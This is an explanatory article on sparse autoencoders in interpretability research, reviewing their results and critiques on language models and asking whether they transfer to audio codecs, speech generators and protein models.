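# Why interpretability methods built for language models may not transfer to generative audio and other modalities

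## What sparse autoencoders do and what they assume

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. Researchers use it to rewrite that activity as a sum of a few parts and to name each part. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. It became well known in 2023 and 2024 through work on language models, where it found parts that respond to Arabic script, DNA sequences and the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers have since trained SAEs on models that generate speech, music and images, but how well the method transfers is an open question. Sound differs from text in several properties the method depends on. Since 2025, several tests have also cast doubt on how well SAEs work on text.

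### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which keep a running vector of numbers for each token and pass it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it back to them. The running vector is called the residual stream. An activation is the vector that the model computes at one layer for one token. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google that several of the studies below use, a residual-stream activation has 2,304 entries.

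A layer is made up of simple units called neurons, and interpreting them one at a time mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron with several unrelated triggers is called polysemantic, and an observer learns little from knowing that it is active.

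The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, spread over many neurons. A space of 2,304 dimensions has room for only 2,304 mutually perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Two random directions in that space typically have a cosine similarity (1 for parallel, 0 for perpendicular) of about 1/√2304, or 0.02 in size. These small overlaps cause interference, which grows with the number of concepts active at once. With 20 concepts active at equal strength, the overlaps add up to about √(20/2304) = 0.09 of a signal on the direction of any absent concept, which is easy to ignore. With 1,000 active, the figure is 0.66, and present and absent concepts become hard to tell apart. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly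 Interpretable Features in Language Models* that without high sparsity (few concepts active at once), interference cancels whatever a network gains from superposition.

The hypothesis has some direct support. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) reviews experiments in which toy models develop superposition when their features are sparse, and probing results that suggest superposition in the early layers of a real language model. Superposition cannot be the only cause of polysemantic neurons, though. Bricken and colleagues trained models with so little simultaneous activity that superposition was impossible, and the neurons still mixed topics. Training favours such neurons because they can lower the prediction loss. For example, with one on-off neuron and four equally likely contexts, each followed by a different token, the average loss is ¾ ln 3 (about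 0.8) if the neuron fires for one context and ln 2 (about 0.7) if it fires for two.

### From activation to features and back

If activations are sums of a few directions from a large set, researchers can try to recover that set. Mathematicians call this problem sparse dictionary learning, and an SAE finds an approximate solution with relatively little compute. Researchers collect millions or billions of activations from one place in the model and train the SAE to reproduce each of them through a middle layer that is wider than the input but has most of its units inactive for any given activation.

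The encoder takes an activation $x$ with $n$ entries and computes a strength for each of $m$ features, where $m$ is usually several times $n$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

Each row of the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ yields one score, the bias $b_{\text{enc}}$ shifts it, and ReLU replaces every negative score with zero. The decoder then adds up the features' directions $d_i$, which are the columns of a second matrix, in proportion to their strengths:

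$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\, d_i$$

A feature is one of these learned directions, together with how strongly it is active. Training adjusts all the weights so as to lower the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} |z_i|$$

The squared error measures how far the reconstruction is from the activation. The L1 penalty is the sum of the feature strengths, multiplied by a coefficient $\lambda$ that the researcher sets. Training would otherwise reduce this penalty by making the directions long and the strengths small, so Cunningham and colleagues fix the length of every direction. The loss doesn't measure meaning or how the model later uses the activation.

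TopK SAEs drop the penalty. They keep the $k$ largest scores at each position and set the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses the number of active features in advance.

In a toy example with two dimensions and three features, $d_1$ = (1, 0) stands for French, $d_2$ = (0, 1) for legal language and $d_3$ = (0.6, 0.8) for French legal language. The activation $x$ = (1.3, 1.5) can be reproduced exactly by French at strength 1.3 plus legal language at strength 1.5. With $\lambda$ = 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.1 × 2.8 = 0.28. The combined feature alone, at strength 1.98, gives (1.19, 1.58), with a squared error of 0.02 and a loss of 0.02 + 0.1 × 1.98 = 0.22. The combined feature therefore has the lower loss, whether or not the model itself treats French legal language as a unit. A TopK SAE with $k$ = 1 whose encoder rows equal the three directions also selects the combined feature, because it computes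 scores of 1.3, 1.5 and 1.98 and keeps only the largest.

Researchers usually summarise an SAE with two numbers. L0 is the average number of features active at one position, so that a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2}$$

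where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. Add three more activations to the toy case: (2, 0), (0, 2) and (0.7, 0.5). The TopK SAE reproduces (2, 0) and (0, 2) exactly and misses the other two points by squared errors of 0.02 and 0.07. The four points vary around their mean, (1, 1), by a total of 4.68, so the explained variance is 1 − 0.09/4.68, or 98 per cent, at an L0 of 1. On real activations the two numbers pull against each other, since each additional active feature improves the reconstruction.

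Several variants adjust how the SAE enforces sparsity. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each feature and set its strength to zero below that threshold. BatchTopK SAEs apply the limit on active features across a batch of activations, so a complicated position can use more features than a simple one. Matryoshka SAEs nest small dictionaries inside large ones and require each to reconstruct the activation by itself, which pushes broad concepts into the small dictionaries.

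### Labelling, probing and steering

An SAE produces thousands or millions of unlabelled directions. Researchers label them automatically by showing a language model the examples on which a feature is most active, having it write a description, and testing the description on other examples. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues used, the language model predicts from the description how active the feature will be on new text, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. In more recent studies, the model is given a mix of activating and non-activating passages and judges whether each one activates the feature, and the score is its accuracy. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5, which would be a respectable score on the older correlation scale.

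To label a feature, researchers look for a concept that matches it. They can also start from a known property, such as the language of a passage, and train a simple classifier called a linear probe to predict it from activations or features. In sparse probing, the classifier can use only a few features, sometimes just one, so a high score means the SAE has concentrated the property in those features.

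Neither technique shows that the model uses the feature. Researchers test this by steering, which means changing a feature or direction while the model runs to change its output. They can subtract a feature from the activation, hold it at a high value, or replace its strength with its strength on another input. The RAVEL benchmark applies such swaps to facts about cities. After an edit that transfers features from "Tokyo" to "Paris", the model should place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. Later studies call this test causal editing.

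### The text results of 2023 and 2024

Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on two small open language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They compared automatic-labelling scores for SAE features, single neurons, random directions and directions from two classical statistical methods, principal and independent component analysis. SAE features scored clearly higher in the early layers, but independent component analysis matched them by layer 4, and in the final layer SAEs had almost no advantage. The scores were also modest in absolute terms. The first five features in one dictionary ranged from −0.11, for "actions performed by a subject or object", to 0.57. The researchers also edited activations in sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to", where the model has to supply the right name. They needed fewer SAE features than principal components to change the model's answer by a given amount.

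Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on 8 billion activations from a transformer with a single layer and 512 neurons, and obtained 4,096 features. One feature was active on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens that activated the feature, and 98 per cent of those that activated it strongly. No single neuron picked out Arabic script in the same way. When the researchers pinned the feature at its maximum, the model's output shifted towards Arabic script. One of the researchers also scored a broader sample of features and neurons without knowing which was which, on a scale where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. The median score was 0 for neurons and 12 for features. When the model ran on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, it kept 79 per cent of the layer's benefit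 to prediction.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tested whether the method would scale by training SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the model's activations. Many features tracked a concept across languages. Some responded to pictures even though the SAE was trained only on text. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, fired on photographs of the bridge. But about 65 per cent of the features in the largest SAE never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens.

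### How firm these results are now

The early studies compared SAE features mainly with neurons, which are a weak baseline. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested whether SAEs help with a task that people already know how to do in other ways. It compared SAE probes with five standard classifiers trained on the raw activations of Gemma-2-9B, using 113 binary classification tasks such as spotting front-page headlines or ungrammatical sentences. To imitate a practitioner's choice, the study selected whichever method did best on validation data, then measured its test score. Adding SAE probes to the available methods lowered that score slightly. SAEs also brought no meaningful gain when training examples were scarce, imbalanced or partly mislabelled.

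One SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English (0.99, where 0.5 is chance), but its score dropped to 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French. Templeton and colleagues had found many features that work across languages, though in a different SAE on a different model. Kantamneni and colleagues also tested an earlier Anthropic report of an advantage for SAE probes. They could partly reproduce it by pooling features over all tokens, and SAEs then did better on 19.6 per cent of datasets, but this fell to 8.7 per cent against a baseline that pools raw activations in a better way. They do not regard their work as a wholesale critique of SAEs. In one result that favours the method, a single SAE feature was right more often than the standard classifier where a grammar dataset had wrong labels.

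*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found that simple baselines steer language models better than SAEs do. In what they call a partial rebuttal, *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) found that SAEs come close to LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, on the same benchmark, provided that a supervised procedure selects and labels the features. This result supports the usefulness of SAE directions for steering more than it supports the method's original promise, which was to find concepts without anyone specifying them. They also report that a low L0 may not be crucial for steering, contrary to an earlier finding.

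A more basic worry is that the scores may not reflect what a model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with random weights, which have learned nothing. In many settings the labelling and reconstruction scores were close to those for trained models. Bricken and colleagues had tried the same control on their one-layer model and thought it reassuring, because the features they got either marked single tokens or made no sense to them. The two findings are compatible, because a feature that marks one particular word is easy to describe, so a dictionary full of such features can get a good average score.

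In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the SAE instead of the model. They also built artificial data whose true directions are known. Each artificial activation has 100 dimensions and is a sum of about 20 directions from a set of 3,200, some of which occur far more often than others. The four SAE types tested each explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Three of them (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, nearly all of them among the most frequent, while TopK recovered 43 per cent. When every direction was equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them and BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200.

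This setting is harder than it looks because its active directions interfere with each other more than those in Gemma-2-2B. By the arithmetic above, 20 active directions in 100 dimensions give a stray signal of √(20/100) = 0.45, compared with 0.26 for 160 active directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions. But TopK's near-perfect score shows that the equal-frequency problem can be solved, and BatchTopK failed it with an explained variance of 0.67. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't prove that an SAE has found the right features.

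The true features in real activations are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted versions. One keeps the decoder directions fixed at their random initial values, and another does the same with the encoder. The third, the "soft-frozen" version, trains the decoder directions but keeps each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random initial value. The scores below are for BatchTopK SAEs on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, at an L0 of 160.

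| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing with one feature | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The headline comparison uses the best handicapped version on each measure, which scores 0.69 on probing, 0.73 on causal editing and 0.87 on automatic labelling, against 0.72, 0.72 and 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. No single random SAE achieves all three scores. The soft-frozen version, which supplies the closest figures on labelling and editing, can still learn a good deal, because a direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can reach a cosine of 0.6 with almost any target, where chance would give 0.02. With a truly random decoder, the causal editing score falls to 0.55. Across all the layers and models in the study, fully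 trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. The authors describe their results as a critique of how the field evaluates SAEs and not as a verdict against SAEs, and the results don't support a much stronger claim.

Gaps of a few hundredths may also be noise. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran each test in SAEBench, the standard suite, five times on one unchanged SAE from the same layer of the same model. A difference between two single runs is reliable only if it reaches 0.035 on one-feature probing or 0.016 on automatic labelling. On single runs, the labelling gap of 0.03 would therefore be reliable, but the probing gap of 0.03 would be too small. Chanin also found that two of the suite's tests can give lower scores the longer an SAE trains. The most dependable test was the probing suite developed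 from the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues.

Later work has made the artificial data more realistic. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates activations whose features are correlated and form hierarchies. SAEs again reconstruct these activations well but learn poor features, and they show the same weak probing results as on real models. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) tests SAEs on an actual language model, a small one trained on children's stories. Only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer may be active at a time, and each active neuron adds a known vector to the output, so an SAE trained on that output should find those vectors. An SAE with the correct number of features and the correct sparsity reconstructed the output well, with a normalised error of 0.038, but its directions were mostly wrong. The average cosine between a true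 vector and the nearest SAE direction was 0.465, compared with 0.709 for a transcoder, a related method that learns to predict a layer's output from its input.

### How the generators work

Researchers now want to apply this method to models that generate output in one of two ways. An autoregressive model computes a probability for every possible next token given all the tokens so far, draws one, appends it and repeats. Language models work this way, and so do many speech and music models. The tokens in these audio models are codes from a neural audio codec, a network that compresses sound into a sequence of codes and decodes them back into sound. Like a language model, such an audio model has one activation per layer and position, and an SAE can attach to it in the same way.

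A diffusion model turns noise into sound or images over many steps. To train one, researchers add a known amount of noise to real examples and adjust the network until it can predict what they added. To generate, they start from pure noise, let the network estimate the noise, remove part of it, and repeat until the result is clean. Most current systems do this on a latent, a compressed representation of the sound or image, which a decoder expands at the end. Flow-matching models predict a direction from noise to data instead, but generate in the same stepwise way. Each step updates the whole output, so every position has a new activation at every step. Anyone training an SAE therefore has to choose which steps to include, a choice that does not arise with text.

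Many generators of both kinds take a written prompt, often through cross-attention. In an attention layer, each position sends out a query vector, which the layer compares with key vectors at other positions; the better the match, the more of that position's value vector flows back. In cross-attention the queries come from the sound or image under construction, and the keys and values come from the encoded prompt:

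$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values, and $d$ is the length of a query. These layers let the word "violin" in the prompt influence every moment of a piece. An SAE feature near one of these layers may respond to the word, to the sound of a violin, or to both.

### The argument against transfer

The case for expecting trouble outside text rests on four premises about why SAEs worked there.

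A text token such as "bridge" has meaning on its own, so a person who sees the tokens that activate a feature can often guess what the feature represents. A slice of sound lasting a few hundredths of a second seldom corresponds to anything a listener would name. Some text tokens are also meaningless on their own. The model that Bricken and colleagues studied splits many Arabic letters into two such tokens, and the Arabic feature typically fires only on the one that completes the letter.

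Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) assume that few features are active at once. Superposition depends on this, as the interference arithmetic shows, and the SAE's loss encourages it. The assumption suits language because most concepts are absent from most sentences. It may suit music less well, because pitch, loudness, timbre and room acoustics are all present in nearly every moment. "Few" is also relative, since nearly 300 active features per token is a small share of an SAE's 34 million but a long list for a person to read.

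Sparse autoencoders are built on the assumption that concepts correspond to directions in a model's activation space. The decoder can only add these directions together at different strengths, which suits a concept that is either absent or present to some degree. A quality that varies along a scale or around a circle, as pitch arguably does, may need several features, each covering only part of its range.

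Automatic labelling assumes that features can be put into words, because it works by testing a description of each feature. This assumption may not hold for audio, since listeners can tell two timbres apart without having a word for either. Labelling is imperfect for text too. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that picked out Italian places with a score of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

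Sound violates each of these assumptions to some degree, so on this argument SAEs should work less well on it. But some violations undermine the decomposition itself, while others may only make its features hard to label. The decomposition is wrong if sound is too dense or if its qualities don't lie along directions. If the problem is that single frames mean little and timbres have no names, the decomposition may still be valid, and researchers could identify features by listening or measuring instead of describing them in words.

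The rival view is that SAEs are weak in general, whatever the modality. The best evidence for it comes from the artificial data, which is constructed to satisfy the sparsity and direction assumptions and involves no tokens or words. Most SAE types fail even there, so a poor result on audio may not be due to anything specific to audio. If the modality is the problem, a trained SAE should beat random and simple baselines by a wide margin on text and a narrow one on audio, and adapting the method to audio should widen the margin. If SAEs are the problem, the margin should be narrow on both. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues made one informal comparison outside text, on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. They compared the images that activated each feature in trained SAEs and in SAEs with random weights. In two of the four layers they examined, some trained features showed clearer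 concepts, but in the other two, many were as hard to interpret as the random ones.

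## What a token means in text and in sound

Interpretability methods built for language models assume that tokens carry meaning. Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* that this assumption fails for audio. Audio is so dense, they write, that a network has to compress it before a generator can use it. The compression obscures what individual tokens mean, so researchers learn less from changing a token and watching how a feature responds.

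This claim conflates three properties that a token may have. A token may be discrete (drawn from a finite list), it may carry meaning, and it may be convenient to work with, so that a researcher can read it, replace it and understand what the replacement changed. English words have all three. The codes of a neural audio codec are discrete, but they mean little individually and are awkward to replace. The amino acids in a protein also mean little individually, but biologists routinely replace them.

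### How a codec turns sound into codes

A digital recording is a list of air-pressure readings, often 24,000 per second. Sequences that long are impractical for a transformer, so most audio generators work on compressed audio. A common tool for compressing it is EnCodec, a codec from Meta. *High Fidelity Neural Audio Compression* (Défossez, Copet and colleagues, 2022) introduced EnCodec, which consists of an encoder, a quantizer and a decoder trained together.

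The encoder slides a series of filters along the recording. Four of its layers shorten the sequence, by factors of 2, 4, 5 and 8, so 320 readings become one frame. A recording with 24,000 readings a second therefore becomes 75 frames a second, each about 13 milliseconds long. Each frame is a vector of 128 numbers, according to *EnCodecMAE* (2023).

The quantizer then replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a learned list, called a codebook, and keeps only the entry's number, which is the code. A single codebook would have to be impossibly large. *SoundStream* (Zeghidour, Luebs and colleagues, 2021), which describes an earlier codec with the same frame rate, gives the example of 6,000 bits a second. Each frame then gets 80 bits, and one codebook that used all of them would need 2<sup>80</sup> entries.

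Their solution, which EnCodec adopted, is residual vector quantization. The quantizer picks the nearest entry in a small codebook, subtracts it from the vector, and passes the residual to a second codebook, then a third, and so on. With eight codebooks of 1,024 entries, each code takes 10 bits, so the total is the same 80 bits, but the quantizer stores only 8,192 vectors.

A toy version with two numbers per frame and three codebooks shows what the codes record:

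| Codebook | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Entry 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (4, 0) | (0, 4) | (−4, 0) | (0, −4) |
| Second | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Third | (0.3, 0) | (0, 0.3) | (−0.3, 0) | (0, −0.3) |

For the frame (3.2, 1.3), the nearest entry in the first codebook is (4, 0), so the first code is 1 and the residual is (−0.8, 1.3). The nearest entry to that residual in the second codebook is (−1, 1), so the second code is 2 and the new residual is (0.2, 0.3). The nearest entry in the third codebook is (0, 0.3), so the third code is also 2. The codec stores the codes 1, 2, 2 and discards the remaining (0.2, 0). The decoder receives the sum of the three entries, (3, 1.3).

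The frame (−0.9, 5.2) lies far from the first one, but its codes are 2, 2, 2, so the two frames share their second and third codes. In the second codebook, code 2 corrects the position given by the first code by slightly lowering the first number and slightly raising the second. Nobody can tell what sound it belongs to without the first code.

The decoder turns the summed vectors back into a waveform. During training, the loss compares this waveform with the original, directly and as a spectrogram. It also penalises output that a second network can distinguish from real recordings. None of these loss terms involves words, notes or instruments.

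A quantized EnCodec frame resembles the output of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) because it is a sum of a few vectors from a large learned set. It uses 8 of 8,192 vectors, which is far sparser than the 160 active features in the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues tested on Gemma-2-2B. The codec has less freedom than an SAE, since it must take exactly one entry from each codebook at a fixed strength. Still, its codes are not readable, even though they are discrete and sparse.

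### Latents without codes

Diffusion and flow-matching generators usually don't use the quantizer. Many of them use a variational autoencoder (VAE), whose encoder outputs a mean and a spread for every number in a frame. During training, the VAE samples a random value from each of these distributions and passes the result to the decoder. The loss rewards accurate reconstruction and also keeps the latents close to a standard normal distribution, so that they fill the space without large gaps. Because of the random sampling, the decoder has to produce similar sounds from nearby latents.

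A frame of this kind is not a token in any ordinary sense. Its exact vector of real numbers hardly ever recurs, so a researcher can't look up its occurrences the way a linguist can look up every "bridge" in a collection of text. The researcher can shift the vector in some direction and listen to the result, but there is no list of possible frames from which to choose a replacement.

An SAE can work with discrete or continuous latents because its input is just a vector. Discreteness matters for counting, searching and swapping tokens, but the SAE's equations don't use it. Paek and colleagues trained SAEs on the continuous VAE latents used by two music generators, Stable Audio Open and DiffRhythm, and on the latents of two codecs, then related the features to measured pitch, loudness and timbre.

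### Six hundred codes a second

*Probing Low Frame Rate Degradation in Neural Audio Codecs* (2026) gives the general formula for a codec's bitrate:

$$R = f_r \cdot n_q \cdot \log_2 |\mathcal{V}|$$

Here $f_r$ is the number of frames per second, $n_q$ the number of codes per frame and $|\mathcal{V}|$ the number of entries in each codebook. For EnCodec at 6 kilobits a second, this is 75 × 8 × 10 = 6,000 bits, carried by 600 codes. Ordinary English speech is about three or four text tokens a second, so EnCodec uses 150 to 200 codes for each text token. Mimi, a newer speech codec designed for a low rate, still produces 100 codes a second, with 12.5 frames a second and 8 codes per frame, each from a codebook of 2,048 entries.

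A token from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries at most 15 bits, so the text of one second of speech takes about 50 bits, less than a hundredth of the 6,000 bits EnCodec uses. Most of those 6,000 bits must therefore describe things that a transcript leaves out, such as the speaker's voice, the room and the microphone. A random EnCodec code is much more likely to help describe one of these than to determine which word someone said.

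Tokenizers also divide text according to its content, while codecs divide audio into frames of equal duration. A second of silence therefore gets 600 codes, the same number as a second of a full orchestra. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SwitchCodec*, consider this a poor fit for very simple or very complex sounds, and built a codec that selects some of its codebooks according to the input.

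Codes are also less tied to a particular language than text tokens are. *Human-1 by Josh Talks* (2026) adapts Moshi, an English spoken-dialogue model that uses Mimi, to Hindi. It keeps Mimi unchanged because Mimi already reproduced Hindi speech adequately. But it had to replace Moshi's text tokenizer, which did not cover the Devanagari script, and retrain every part of the model that depended on the old vocabulary.

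### Codes trained to carry speech sounds

EnCodec's codes are called acoustic because they serve only to help reproduce the sound. Several newer codecs train some of their codes to carry linguistic content as well. Researchers usually call these codes "semantic", but they mainly carry phonetic information, which helps to tell one speech sound from another.

*SpeechTokenizer* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is an early example. It starts from EnCodec's design and adds a loss term that pulls the output of the first codebook towards the internal vectors of HuBERT. HuBERT is a speech model trained to predict hidden stretches of untranscribed recordings, and its vectors contain a lot of phonetic information. The other seven codebooks record whatever else the decoder needs.

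The researchers then tested how much text each codec's codes contain. They trained a small network to read the text directly from the codes. Separately, they decoded the codes into sound and transcribed it with Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. The table gives the percentage of words transcribed incorrectly and how closely the decoded voice matched the original speaker (1 is a perfect match).

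| Codes used | Errors reading the codes | Errors after decoding | Speaker similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec, first code only | 61.5 | 38.3 | 0.92 |
| EnCodec, all eight | 30.9 | 5.1 | 0.98 |
| SpeechTokenizer, first code only | 15.6 | 9.6 | 0.74 |
| SpeechTokenizer, all eight | 16.0 | 5.0 | 0.97 |

Whisper's error rate on the original recordings was 4.6 per cent, so EnCodec's eight codes preserve nearly all the words. The small network still got almost a third of them wrong. Part of that gap arises because Whisper is a much stronger recogniser than a two-layer network trained on 100 hours of speech. But the same network made about half as many errors on SpeechTokenizer's codes, so the form of EnCodec's codes also makes the words harder to recover.

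Compression doesn't explain why SpeechTokenizer's codes are easier to read than EnCodec's. SpeechTokenizer compresses speech more heavily, to 4,000 bits a second instead of the 6,000 used by the version of EnCodec in this test. The difference in readability comes from what each codec was trained to do. Compression doesn't make text tokens unreadable either, since byte-pair encoding, a common method for building a language model's vocabulary, began as a data-compression algorithm.

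Like SpeechTokenizer, Mimi uses one code for content and seven for acoustic detail. Forcing phonetic content into the first code of a residual chain lowered sound quality, because the later codes had to correct whatever the first one left out. Mimi's designers therefore moved the phonetic code out of the chain to sit beside the other seven. *Factorized RVQ-GAN For Disentangled Speech Tokenization* (2025) goes further and trains separate codes for speech sounds and for words.

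### What "Codec Does Matter" found

In *Codec Does Matter*, Ye, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested whether the kind of code affects a generator by training VALL-E, a text-to-speech model that works like a language model, on the codes of several codecs. With EnCodec's codes, VALL-E sometimes garbled its text, turning "came so near to London" into "camsel knew to lunglan". That example is extreme, and the average word error rate with EnCodec was 6.4 per cent.

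In the most careful comparison, the researchers trained two codecs on the same data with the same settings. One was purely acoustic. The other, X-Codec, also received HuBERT's vectors as input and had to reconstruct them along with the sound. VALL-E's word error rate fell from 7.7 per cent with the acoustic codec to 4.1 per cent with X-Codec. The rate for real speech was 2.2 per cent.

To find the cause, the researchers ran an ABX test. It takes two recordings of one short sound sequence, such as "beg", and one of a similar sequence, such as "bag". It counts an error if a codec's vectors for two different sequences are closer together than its vectors for the matching pair. Guessing would give an error rate of 50 per cent. The acoustic codec's rate was 20.1 per cent with all eight codes, and X-Codec's was 3.3 per cent, as low as HuBERT's. So acoustic codes distinguish speech sounds, though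 not well.

For speech, the "semantic shortcoming" in the paper's subtitle is phonetic. Distinguishing "beg" from "bag" does not require knowing what either word means. The results for other sounds come closer to meaning in the everyday sense. For these, the researchers replaced HuBERT with a version trained on general audio and compared how well simple classifiers could use each codec's output. X-Codec raised the score from 40 to 70 on a set of environmental sounds and from 36 to 52 on recognising instruments. Codes can therefore carry information about content in music too, but with some loss of fidelity. On speech, X-Codec's reconstructions were further from the original spectrogram, although an automatic rating of naturalness went up.

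Paek and colleagues claim that compression makes perturbation harder to interpret, citing this study and a survey of codecs, *Towards audio language modeling* (2024). The support is indirect. Ye and colleagues measured how well a generator speaks and how well codes separate sounds, but they didn't train SAEs or change single codes to see what a feature would do. A code with more content also may not be easier for an SAE to decompose. In *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that for accents it sometimes isn't.

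### Replacing a word and replacing a code

Suppose a feature in a language model has a strength of 8 on the last word of "She walked across the bridge". When a researcher replaces "bridge" with "viaduct", the strength is 7, and with "stage" it is 0. The feature evidently depends on neither the spelling of "bridge" nor the idea of walking across something. The researcher can rule out these explanations because they knew beforehand what each replacement would change and what it would keep.

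Now suppose a feature in a speech model has a strength of 8 somewhere in a recording of the same sentence. The word "bridge" might last 0.4 seconds, which in EnCodec is 30 frames and 240 codes. The researcher changes the fifth code in one frame from 310 to 742. These numbers are only labels, so 742 is no more similar to 741 than to 12. The change shifts one frame by the difference between two codebook entries, and the decoder spreads the effect over neighbouring moments. A listener might hear a faint click or nothing.

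If the feature's strength drops to 6, the researcher learns very little. The feature might track the consonant, the voice or a band of noise, or it might have reacted to a combination of codes that never occurs in real recordings. The next experiment isn't obvious, because nobody has a list of codes that mean nearly the same thing as code 742.

This comparison somewhat favors text because the researcher chose the words carefully. Replacing "bridge" with a random token such as "ification" would be nearly as uninformative as changing the code. A researcher working on sound can also choose edits carefully, by altering the recording and encoding it again. The speaker could say "viaduct" instead, or software could raise the pitch by a semitone or add an echo. Each of these edits changes many codes at once, but a listener would describe it as a single change.

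Researchers can also swap codes if they swap enough of them. Zhang and colleagues combined the first codes of one person's sentence with later codes from another person saying something else. When codes two to four came from the second speaker, the decoded speech kept most of the first speaker's words (11.7 per cent errors) and moved towards the second speaker's voice (a similarity of 0.80, where real recordings score 0.93). When all seven later codes did, the similarity rose only to 0.82 and the errors rose to 35.4 per cent. The later codes may carry part of the words, or the decoder may handle mismatched codes badly. Either way, the experiment showed that SpeechTokenizer stores most of the information about a voice in the later codes, which changing a single code could not have shown.

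Paek and colleagues are therefore right about single codes, but their point is more about the size of an edit than about whether one is possible. It also matters less for labelling than they suggest, because automatic labelling of text features mostly works without replacing anything. Text is easier to label because it is easy to inspect, whereas a 13-millisecond frame, or one of the 20-millisecond tokens of the music generator MusicGen, is too short to recognise by ear.

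### Activations already hold context

An SAE inside a generator takes activations as input, not raw tokens, and by the middle layers of a transformer the activation at one position contains information from many others. A single audio frame may mean nothing in isolation, but its activation can still reflect the word being spoken or the key of the piece if that helps the model predict what comes next.

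This objection is strong against the general argument but weaker against Paek and colleagues' version. They trained their SAEs on latents that no generator had processed. An EnCodec latent has some context, because the encoder ends in a recurrent network that carries information forward from earlier frames, but the codec keeps that information only if it helps rebuild the sound.

Text tokens can be fragments too. In the model that Bricken and colleagues studied, Arabic letters are split across tokens. Some tokenizers split every number into single digits, so the 7 in "1970" and the 7 in "0.07" are the same token. A language model has to infer what such a fragment contributes from the surrounding tokens, just as an audio model does with a frame.

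Meaningful tokens may even have made SAEs on text look better than they are. The labelling scores for Heap and colleagues' untrained models suggest that an SAE can get credit for features that merely mark the current word. Such features would get no credit if the tokens had no meaning.

### Protein language models

Proteins provide that test. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 standard types, each written as a letter. A protein language model takes these letters as its tokens and learns to predict hidden ones. Amino acids are discrete, but they resemble letters more than words because a single one carries little meaning. Leucine, for example, occurs in nearly every protein, and you can learn almost nothing about what a protein does from finding leucine at one position.

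Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained SAEs on all six layers of the smallest version of ESM-2, a widely used protein model. They compared the features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database that labels parts of proteins by structure or function. They gave each feature-concept pair an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the feature's activity that falls inside the labeled regions) with recall (the share of labeled regions the feature finds). They counted a pair as a match if it scored above 0.5 on each of two separate sets of proteins.

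The best layer had 2,548 matching features, whereas no layer had more than 46 matching neurons. The features covered up to 143 concepts, and the neurons covered 15.

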